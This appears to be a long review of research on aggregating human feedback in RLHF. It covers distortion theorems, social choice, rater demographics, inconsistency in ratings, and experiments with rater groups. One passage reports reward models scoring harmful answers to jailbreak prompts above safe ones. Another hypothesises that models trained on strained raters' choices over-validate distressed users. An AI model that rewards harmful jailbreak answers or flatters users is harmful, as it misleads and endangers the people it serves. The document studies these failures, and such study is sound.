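Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility even when people disagree, as long as their departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer. Simple inattention might roughly meet these conditions, but a division between A's supporters and B's supporters does not, because some answers divide people much more than others.

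They illustrate the harmful kind with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little time but deprives a minority of information that could determine whether they can afford college. If 80% of the chatbot's actual users are well off, even a pool of raters that represents them perfectly gives the same result.

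Changing how the reward model is fitted cannot solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any deterministic procedure that learns only from anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data. Recruiting more raters of every kind would not remove this limit, because it would only add more anonymous comparisons. In theory, the average could be recovered from accurate numerical scores.

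The researchers tested one consequence on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged about half the comparisons on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

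They then trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range would indicate hidden disagreement. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The ratings were the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from using them better. The experiment did not test a chatbot trained on the reward model.

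Real reward models can fail in another way because they score all answers with one set of parameters and so cannot set each answer's score separately. A theorem by Halpern and colleagues shows that a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can score one answer above another that every rater prefers, even when the model is fitted to every rater's complete preferences. Later work extends this to some more complex models. The theorem does not show that such cases are common. Where one occurs, new raters from the same population would not help, because they would all agree with the old ones.

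### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Their programme, which grew out of a workshop in December 2023, covers who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. They think a rule for combining feedback would be fairer and more widely accepted if developers chose it deliberately rather than adopting it without noticing.

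The field's most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group rank A above B if everyone does, and that its ranking of A against B depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. Borda's rule avoids a dictator but violates the second condition, which is why a paraphrase of C could change whether B or C came out ahead.

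Arrow's theorem implies that developers have to give up at least one desirable property when they combine ratings, but they can choose which, and some methods are still better than others. It also implies a drawback of diversity that advocates of diversity seldom mention. The conflict between these properties does not arise in a narrow pool whose members agree, but it may arise when developers recruit people who disagree with them.

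Conitzer and colleagues still favour diverse input, partly because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. When a company cannot ask everyone a system affects, they suggest choosing raters the way members of citizens' assemblies are chosen, or letting those affected elect or appoint representatives. They also suggest that, instead of choosing between two answers, raters could approve several, give scores or comment on whole conversations. The system could then present a few answers that together represent what people want. The paper proposes these ideas for research but does not test them.

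### How much can users lose?

A method that sometimes picks the wrong answer might still be nearly as good as the best one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the achievable average utility. In the 60/40 example, if each person gets no utility from the answer they like less, the average utility is 4 for B and 1.8 for A. RLHF with a very small τ almost always gives A, so the ratio is about 2.2.

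The analysis makes favourable assumptions about the raters. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, and the raters are an arbitrarily large random sample of users. Advocates of a more representative pool want roughly these raters, so recruiting better ones cannot remove the remaining losses. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and lets the policy be any distribution whose KL divergence from the starting model stays within a limit. The researchers show that this limit is equivalent to a KL penalty.

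The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Some papers also use β for the KL penalty, which is unrelated. If someone picks the best possible answer over the worst one 99% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of using a reward model that scores each answer separately. Each policy gives an answer, and the policy whose answer a randomly chosen rater would prefer wins. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. When one answer wins every head-to-head contest, the ideal policy always gives that answer. When majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses among answers at random, with set probabilities. For the 23 raters above, it would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, although C won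 under Borda's rule.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per rater | At least about β/2 in the worst case | At least about β/2 in the worst case |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, and at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound if the answers in a pair are not drawn independently |

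These approximations hold for large β. When β is 4.6, Nash learning has a distortion of at most 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best possible average. Without a KL limit, the corresponding guarantee for RLHF is about 18%. DPO has the same ideal policy as RLHF and therefore the same distortion.

The loss of about β/2 is unavoidable with one comparison from each rater. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Users in the first group almost always choose the special answer, and those in the second lean slightly against it. The two effects cancel, so every comparison between any two answers comes out 50–50. No method can then identify the special answer, even though its average value is 2.34 times that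 of any other.

However, in this case the special answer is worth only 0.023 and the others 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large ratio can correspond to a small absolute loss. The bounds are also worst cases and do not show how often a chatbot's users come close to them.

More reliable raters make the worst case worse, because β is larger for people who choose more consistently. A rater who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is, whereas an occasional slip suggests that the two answers are close. Training raters to be consistent should reduce noise on factual questions, but it can hide how strongly people prefer one answer when values conflict.

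Nash learning offers a better guarantee than RLHF, but it does not always produce a better result. In the 60/40 example it also chooses A, because A wins 57% of comparisons. It addresses the problem of reducing many comparisons to one set of scores, but it cannot recover information missing from the comparisons.

### The dispute over exponential losses

RLHF's exponential losses come from a different kind of example. Here is a version of it with β still at 4.6:

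| | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C, and the KL limit lets the policy move freely between A and B but not towards C. The policy should choose A, which is worth 0.21 on average, over B, which is worth 0.05. Raters would prefer A to B about 70% of the time if asked. But about 99% of the comparisons that involve A or B are against C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the minority who love B. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and users get about a quarter of the average value the policy could have given them. In examples like this one, the ratio of the achievable value to the value users get can grow exponentially with β.

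The example depends on comparisons that frequently include an answer the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons match the starting model's answers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier paper, answer that question in RLHF's favour in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model, not to the algorithm itself.

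They study RLHF with a cap on the reward scores. If the starting model generates the answers that raters compare, there is no mismatch and distortion is of order β. No method can guarantee better, up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, distortion in one representative setting is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is an upper bound on the natural logarithm of how many times as common an answer is in the comparisons as under the starting model. B must be at least 4.6 if some answer is 100 times as common in the comparisons, and at least 13.8 if it is a million times as common. Distortion therefore rises slowly unless the mismatch is extreme. In their summary for general readers, they conclude that RLHF does not usually fail just because users differ.

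Both papers can be right, because Gölz and colleagues allow any comparisons and look for the worst outcome, while Oko and colleagues show which feature of the comparisons produces it. Oko and colleagues answer one serious objection to the method, at least for a version with capped scores. Their result doesn't directly support the call for more varied raters, since both papers already assume raters who represent the users. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting comparisons of answers like those the starting model gives, and by being careful about reusing comparisons of other models' answers, though a loss of order β remains either way.

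### Learning more from each rater

The unavoidable part of the loss depends on how much each rater reveals. One answer from each person cannot show whether people are generally indifferent or split into two equal camps with strong views. A second answer from each person helps, because people with strong views tend to answer more consistently than indifferent people.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. Developers could then pursue any goal, including one that protects minorities. Choosing the best of three answers can be similarly informative, and so can the time people take to decide.

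InstructGPT's contractors each ranked answers to more than 800 prompts on average, so the links between one person's choices could have been recorded. Standard training does not use these links, and using them would require a new method. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons do not improve the worst case for RLHF or Nash learning. For some purposes, keeping track of who gave each rating may be more useful than hiring another rater.

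Another option is to give different users different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) considers chatbots that have some information about each user, such as custom instructions or memory of earlier chats. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that could recognise the two groups could give A to A's supporters and B to B's. Average utility would be 5.8, compared with 4 for the best single answer and 1.8 for the answer that wins most comparisons.

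Real groups overlap, so a user who is both a doctor and a parent can't receive one policy as a doctor and another as a parent. One algorithm combines the policies for all the groups a user belongs to and learns from one comparison per rater. With enough raters, it provably achieves a distortion of about β/2 within every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the worst case is no better than without groups.

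One test ran the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model made up for six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a chatbot, and four coffees are much easier to learn about than the possible answers to a question.

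The theorem assumes that developers name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, both when collecting ratings and when answering users. Recruitment then matters a great deal, because the accuracy for each group depends on how many of its members gave ratings. If raters are a random sample of users, reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes a total pool about 50 times as large as for a group that makes up half. Deliberately recruiting from small groups would presumably reduce the total number of raters needed. Under ordinary RLHF, the same recruits would only shift an average that the majority may still dominate.

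## Surveys and audits of who rates and what the ratings measure

The distortion theorems assume that raters are a random sample of users, and that each rater chooses according to preferences they really have. Surveys and audits can test both assumptions. Most evidence about who the raters are is old, because developers publish little about the people they hire. The evidence about whether raters have stable preferences is newer, and it poses problems for both critics and defenders of RLHF.

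### The people who rated InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wanted people who would notice what different demographic groups might find harmful. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

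Candidates also flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI's researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for at least 75% agreement, though they did not apply this cutoff strictly. They graded the replies themselves, looking for an average of 6 out of 7. So candidates who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired, whatever their group.

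Nineteen raters, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, men and women were fairly balanced, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures, and the raters who did not answer may have been different.

Two checks suggest that replacing these raters with similar people would have changed little. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. The researchers also divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from.

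Neither check shows what very different raters would have done, because all the raters came through the same two companies. Raters also had few chances to disagree about values, since only about 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinions and about 1% asked for a moral judgement. Raters from different countries may well agree about which story follows the user's instructions but disagree about abortion.

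### What is public about raters now

Later accounts add little. In 2025, Lodoen and Orchard described OpenAI's raters as mainly Filipino and Bangladeshi and aged 25 to 34, and Anthropic's as largely white. They took this from another paper and gave no dates or sample sizes, so their description may be of teams from several years earlier.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews public reporting on the rater workforce as of September 2026. According to these reports, large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, often in concentrated teams on low pay, and some annotation platforms have tens of thousands of workers. Public sources typically do not show how vendors assign the work, or whether the people who compare chatbots' answers also label violent or abusive material. Preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably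 identify the rater.

Some raters are AI models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the developers of Tulu 3, an open model, had GPT-4o judge the new comparisons they used for preference training. Identifying the raters behind Tulu 3 therefore also requires knowing who rated GPT-4o's answers.

Outsiders therefore cannot properly check the claim that today's commercial raters are too few or too alike. It may be true, but the best public evidence for it covers 19 people who worked on a 2022 model. Researchers have mostly studied whose views the models express instead.

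### Whose views the models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of language models' answers with those of Americans in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the percentages of Americans who had chosen them, both overall and in 60 demographic groups.

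The gap in opinions between the models and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only to predict text tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthier and more educated people. One OpenAI model gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, though the public was far more divided.

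A model's opinions can resemble those of the young contractors who rated OpenAI's answers without their ratings having caused the resemblance. The text a model learns from before RLHF already contains some people's opinions more often than others'. Comparing models before and after feedback removes part of this problem, but between those two points developers also add example answers, choose new prompts and write instructions. OpenAI's evaluation instructions, for example, counted denigrating members of certain groups as harmful. If raters had similar instructions during training, a conservative and a liberal who both followed them would have pushed the model in the same direction.

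The survey also compared models only with groups of Americans, while many of InstructGPT's raters seem to have lived in Southeast Asia. If those raters had passed on their own political opinions, the model might have moved towards views common there, and a survey of Americans could not identify that shift.

A small τ can turn a modest majority among raters into an answer that the policy gives almost every time, so a 99% approval rating for Biden does not require a lopsided pool of raters. Nobody has shown that a small τ produced that rating, though, and raters may never have compared answers about Biden.

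Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison beyond the United States in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in total, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied far more than the models' answers did.

The survey is better evidence of a general problem than a comparison involving one or two companies. If each model had simply taken on its raters' opinions, models from companies with different raters should differ more. The companies may all hire similar raters, but they also train on similar text, and many use answers written by other models. Strong optimisation could narrow the range of answers further. The survey cannot separate these causes.

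Zhang and colleagues identified one cause that a more diverse pool of raters would not remove. Raters can choose only between the answers they see, and answers sampled from the same model tend to be alike. Suppose religious and secular raters compare two pieces of entirely secular marriage advice, one short and one detailed. Both groups may choose the detailed one. The reward model then learns that people like detail, but not whether they prefer religious or secular advice, even if the raters represent the whole world.

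To fix this, the researchers prompt the model to produce a set of deliberately different answers. In their tests, this substantially improved how well training methods learned conflicting preferences. They then used the technique to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The dataset varies both the raters and the answers, which seems right, because diverse raters would have little to disagree about if the answers were nearly identical, and ratings from one narrow group would record only that group's tastes.

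### Do ratings record preferences?

All of this assumes that a rating expresses something the rater thinks. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, which could happen in at least two ways. Raters might have firm preferences, with 84% preferring one answer in a typical pair and 16% preferring the other. Or every rater might waver in the same way, choosing one answer 84% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters would agree equally often in both cases, so researchers have to have the same person rate the same pair twice to tell the cases apart.

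In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF researchers have put great effort into combining people's preferences but much less into checking that the ratings are preferences at all. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists have also found that people may choose A over B when asked to pick one, but rate B higher when scoring each separately.

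Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and illustrate them with scores that one person gave to the same answer on different occasions, on scales running up to 100.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to enter something | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
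| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or reads carelessly | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
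| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between people |

The types call for different responses to disagreement. If two people have genuine preferences that conflict, a developer might give them different chatbots. If neither has a preference, personalising the chatbot would fit it to noise.

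Repeating a question does not reveal whether raters interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each could apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or using statistical tests that compare how different groups interpret the same item. The unclear instructions that Coyne criticises could cause similar hidden differences in interpretation.

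### How often raters contradict themselves

Few preference datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that contain enough similar items. In PRISM, people from many countries score chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

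By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures should be read with caution. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical answers, and in the rest the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one answer. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM, based on 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity. The paper does not explain the difference, but if the larger set matches prompts without matching answers, it would contain many more justified differences in ratings.

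The researchers then narrowed PRISM to 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These cases cannot show how common each type is in RLHF. The researchers chose cases with inconsistent scores and did not report how many identical items received consistent ones. They also judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each item. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes largely because the researchers could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Someone who scored the same greeting 10 because it was dull and 100 because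 it was polite would produce the same data as someone with no preference.

The sample also only weakly supports the paper's warning that such failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political values, and none of them was a non-attitude. All 25 non-attitudes involved small talk (18 cases) or factual questions (seven). A developer could stop asking for fine-grained scores on such items.

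PluriHarms gives a better view of sensitive questions, though its result rests on just seven pairs of prompts. The 35.7% figure includes four pairs that the researchers expected people to score differently, such as a milder and a more graphic request for a story about animal cruelty. On a stricter count, 78 of the 673 pairs of scores (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In 31 of these, a rater scored the supposedly less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher. The other 47 came from three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent:

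| What both prompts asked about | Average harm scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows have similar numbers of inconsistent raters but different consequences for training. On the security question, raters changed their scores in both directions and the average barely moved, so hiring more raters would deal with the inconsistency. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed. That fall behaves like a bias the raters share, so a larger pool would only measure it more precisely.

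However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and reasonable people could disagree. One reactor prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater might think the first sounds more like sabotage. A further survey by the researchers found similar wording effects, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

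Both datasets also use scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Someone who scores an answer 87 and later 54 would still prefer it both times to one they consistently score 20. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. So how often people change their scores doesn't show how often they would reverse a choice.

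When raters without a preference choose at random, they weaken the training signal more than they distort it. If raters with a preference choose A over B 90% of the time, but 30% of all choices are random, A wins 78% of comparisons. Its fitted lead over B falls from 2.2 points to about 1.3, but A still ranks first. The danger is greater if raters without a preference all rely on the same cue, such as length, because the reward model can then learn to reward that cue.

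### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes collective verdicts about harm. They grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child safety and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the person treats a theme consistently, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the theme makes no difference to their scores. Most people had ratios below 1.

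On average, people with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than people above the median did. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers counted a score above 50 as harmful, and they report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

It is unclear how the 18.6% figure was calculated. The simulation in the paper's appendix repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. If the 18.6% figure adds these two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters alone flipped only about 11% of verdicts.

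A more serious problem is that variation within a theme can be a sign of good judgement. For example, requests for advice on protecting children online and on grooming them could both fall under child safety. A careful rater should score them very differently, which gives that rater a higher ratio than someone who scores everything about child safety as extremely harmful. Some of the people labelled inconsistent may therefore be paying more attention to what each prompt asks, which might also be why they find fewer prompts harmful.

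The experiment shows that selecting raters by this measure changes the results, but not that it improves them. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Filtering would also make the pool of raters stricter about harm, which changes whose values count even if the developer presents it as quality control.

Personal characteristics did little to identify inconsistent raters. The researchers tried to predict 97 people's ratios across themes from race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and other characteristics. None had more than a small effect. The sample is too small to rule out weak relationships, but the results give no reason to expect that recruiting from more groups would make ratings more or less consistent.

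Differences between themes accounted for about 51% of the variation in the ratios that those characteristics left unexplained, while lasting differences between people accounted for about 11%. This weakens the case for better raters as the main remedy, at least for this kind of inconsistency. Replacing the less consistent people would address a small part of it, while clearer questions or better-defined categories might address more.

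### Objections and cheaper checks

Boredom or distraction could explain much of the inconsistency in ratings, but not all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Still, a person can pass an attention check and then rush through repeated greetings. The researchers acknowledge that one cannot tell from scores alone which mental process produced them.

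Another objection is that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters. For example, a reward model can include a parameter for each rater's reliability or each question's difficulty. The researchers agree that such models could help, but argue that a single noise term would treat a rater with no opinion the same as one whose opinion depends on the question's wording. Developers need to discard the first rater's rating and reconsider the question they asked the second. That is a good reason to collect repeated ratings, though a detailed enough statistical model might then use them to tell the two raters apart.

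Defenders of current practice can also point out that RLHF works well enough, and that errors may average out over many ratings. The reactor prompts show how averaging can fail, but seven pairs are too few to tell how often it does. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are and how they affect trained models. They also accept that human ratings may become less important as developers use more automatic rewards, but they expect human judgement to remain central to safety training and personalisation.

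Cost is the easiest objection to answer. In one example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per item, for a total of $5,000. Asking each rater to repeat 5% of the items adds $250. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, so that raters don't just remember their earlier answers. The repeats would identify very unreliable raters, but testing different wordings takes more work, and full studies with interviews and repeat sessions could add half the original cost or more.

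The researchers also want raters to have an "unsure" option. This isn't a radical change to RLHF, since contractors in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots could already say they couldn't compare two clips. The researchers conclude that developers can keep using RLHF, but should check whether ratings measure preferences before, or at least while, they improve how they combine the ratings.

### The raters' state of mind

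Asking raters the same question twice may not reveal a lasting error, because someone who is exhausted all week may give the same distorted rating on Monday and Friday. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check for this. They suggest that stress or distress could change what raters reward, and that colleagues working under the same conditions might all change in the same direction. Agreement between raters would then be a poor test of quality, because it could result from the shared strain.

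Their main hypothesis is that, in conversations about distress, raters under prolonged strain may prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions, and delay practical advice. A model trained on these raters' choices might respond this way to someone who is grieving, while answering factual questions normally.

So far, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have shown only that the mechanism is mathematically possible. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it raises their chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall rate then rises three points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the fitted gap between the answers becomes about 0.12. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy gives the validating one 53% of the time with τ at 1, but 77% with τ at 0.1.

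Averaging ratings does not remove the shift, even if raters work independently, and shared conditions make the shift harder to measure. In the researchers' hypothetical example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same group, provide only as much independent information as about 48 people would. Every number in these calculations is an assumption, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

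The evidence of strain on raters comes mainly from related jobs. Researchers and journalists have documented distress among content moderators and people who label harmful material for AI companies. Public records do not show whether some of these workers also compare chatbot answers, or whether raters see disturbing material in the answers they compare. The 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a satisfaction survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. They were a small group who chose to respond, so their answers cannot rule out strain among other raters.

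The proposal makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. The other four are about models. Models should show the pattern mainly in emotional conversations, and those whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most in these conversations. Models should also offer much more validation than redirection, and give supportive replies in borderline cases where other models refuse.

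A planned pilot would use 200 prompts, including neutral ones and ones about trauma and loneliness, and collect five answers to each from three versions of Tulu 3. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It cannot test whether strained raters caused that style, especially since GPT-4o judged the comparisons in Tulu 3's preference training. Intentional design, system prompts and other training data could also produce a warm chatbot.

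If the hypothesis is correct, the raters' working conditions are at fault. Shorter shifts, better support and less exposure to disturbing material might fix the problem, but recruiting people from more countries to work under the same conditions would not. A proper test would follow individual raters over time or randomly assign them to different conditions, while keeping the answers they compare the same. The companies and their vendors hold most of the records needed to follow raters over time.

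## Experiments that change who rates

Surveys show that people rate answers differently, but not how much a model would change if different people had rated its training data. To learn that, researchers have to train the same model on different people's ratings and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with American and German raters. They also processed the same ratings in several ways, so their experiments address both the choice of raters and the method.

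### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About half lived in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant read five prompts with a language model's answers and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, with about three raters per pair. Raters of the same pair disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

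All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the raters saw answers that expressed different values.

The groups differed modestly. Ali and colleagues describe men as rating answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants were more likely than white participants to do so. If 50% of white participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of otherwise similar Black participants would. Americans and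 Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. In each comparison, the two groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

| Groups compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the trained models | Most ratings each group could have supplied | Agreement within each group |
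|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 2,550 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 1,040 | 0.39 and 0.33 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 690 | 0.35 and 0.44 |

The toxicity scores run from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness is a yes-or-no judgement, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred passed. Each person gave five ratings per quality, so the size of the smaller group sets the limits on the number of ratings.

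All three differences are statistically significant, and the researchers report that they are consistent across the seven models. They were also specific to the quality being rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings, for example, were not noticeably more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's. This supports the defenders of RLHF, because changing only the raters changed the models' behaviour in a direction traceable to the ratings.

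However, the effects are small for such extreme changes to the pool. No developer chooses between an all-male pool and an all-female one. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of women, raising that share from 30% to 50% would lower toxicity by only 0.007. Training on everyone's ratings lowered it by 0.242, so men and women presumably taught the models much the same thing about toxicity.

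The prompts and measures probably made the groups look more different than they would on ordinary requests. Men and women are likely to disagree more about answers to a hostile question about women than about help with a spreadsheet. Ali and colleagues also trained the groups' models on the qualities where the survey had already found differences. Gender made no significant difference to ratings of emotional awareness, so they had no reason to expect that changing the raters' gender would change a model much on that measure. But questions about religion or abortion might divide people more than these prompts did.

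The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values of 0.33 to 0.44 mean that people within each group disagreed a great deal. Some of that disagreement probably arises because people are inconsistent when they rate the same thing twice, and some because of lasting differences between, say, two conservatives. Either way, a rater's sex, race or politics is little help in predicting how that person will rate a particular answer. A developer who recruits by those categories gets only a small part of the variety among raters.

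### Whose idea of toxicity and empathy?

Conservatives and Black participants were more willing to call answers emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps these raters applied a lower standard, and the models learned to meet only that. Or perhaps the raters value forms of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini does not count, in which case a different judge might have reversed the result.

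Ali and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. More importantly, the check doesn't show whether the judge agrees with the groups whose ratings were used in training.

The people who want more varied raters mainly want models that serve neglected groups better. The experiment did not test this, because a single automated judge scored every model by the same standard. It shows that a group's ratings affect the model trained on them, but not whether members of that group would be happier with that model. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the models' answers to new conservative and liberal raters and ask whether each group preferred the model trained on ratings from people like them.

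### The same raters, handled differently

Ali and colleagues also kept the whole pool and changed only how they handled disagreements between raters. They do not report the sizes of the resulting training sets, but the survey's totals imply roughly how many labels each could have contained.

| What went into training | Labels available, at most | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
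| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
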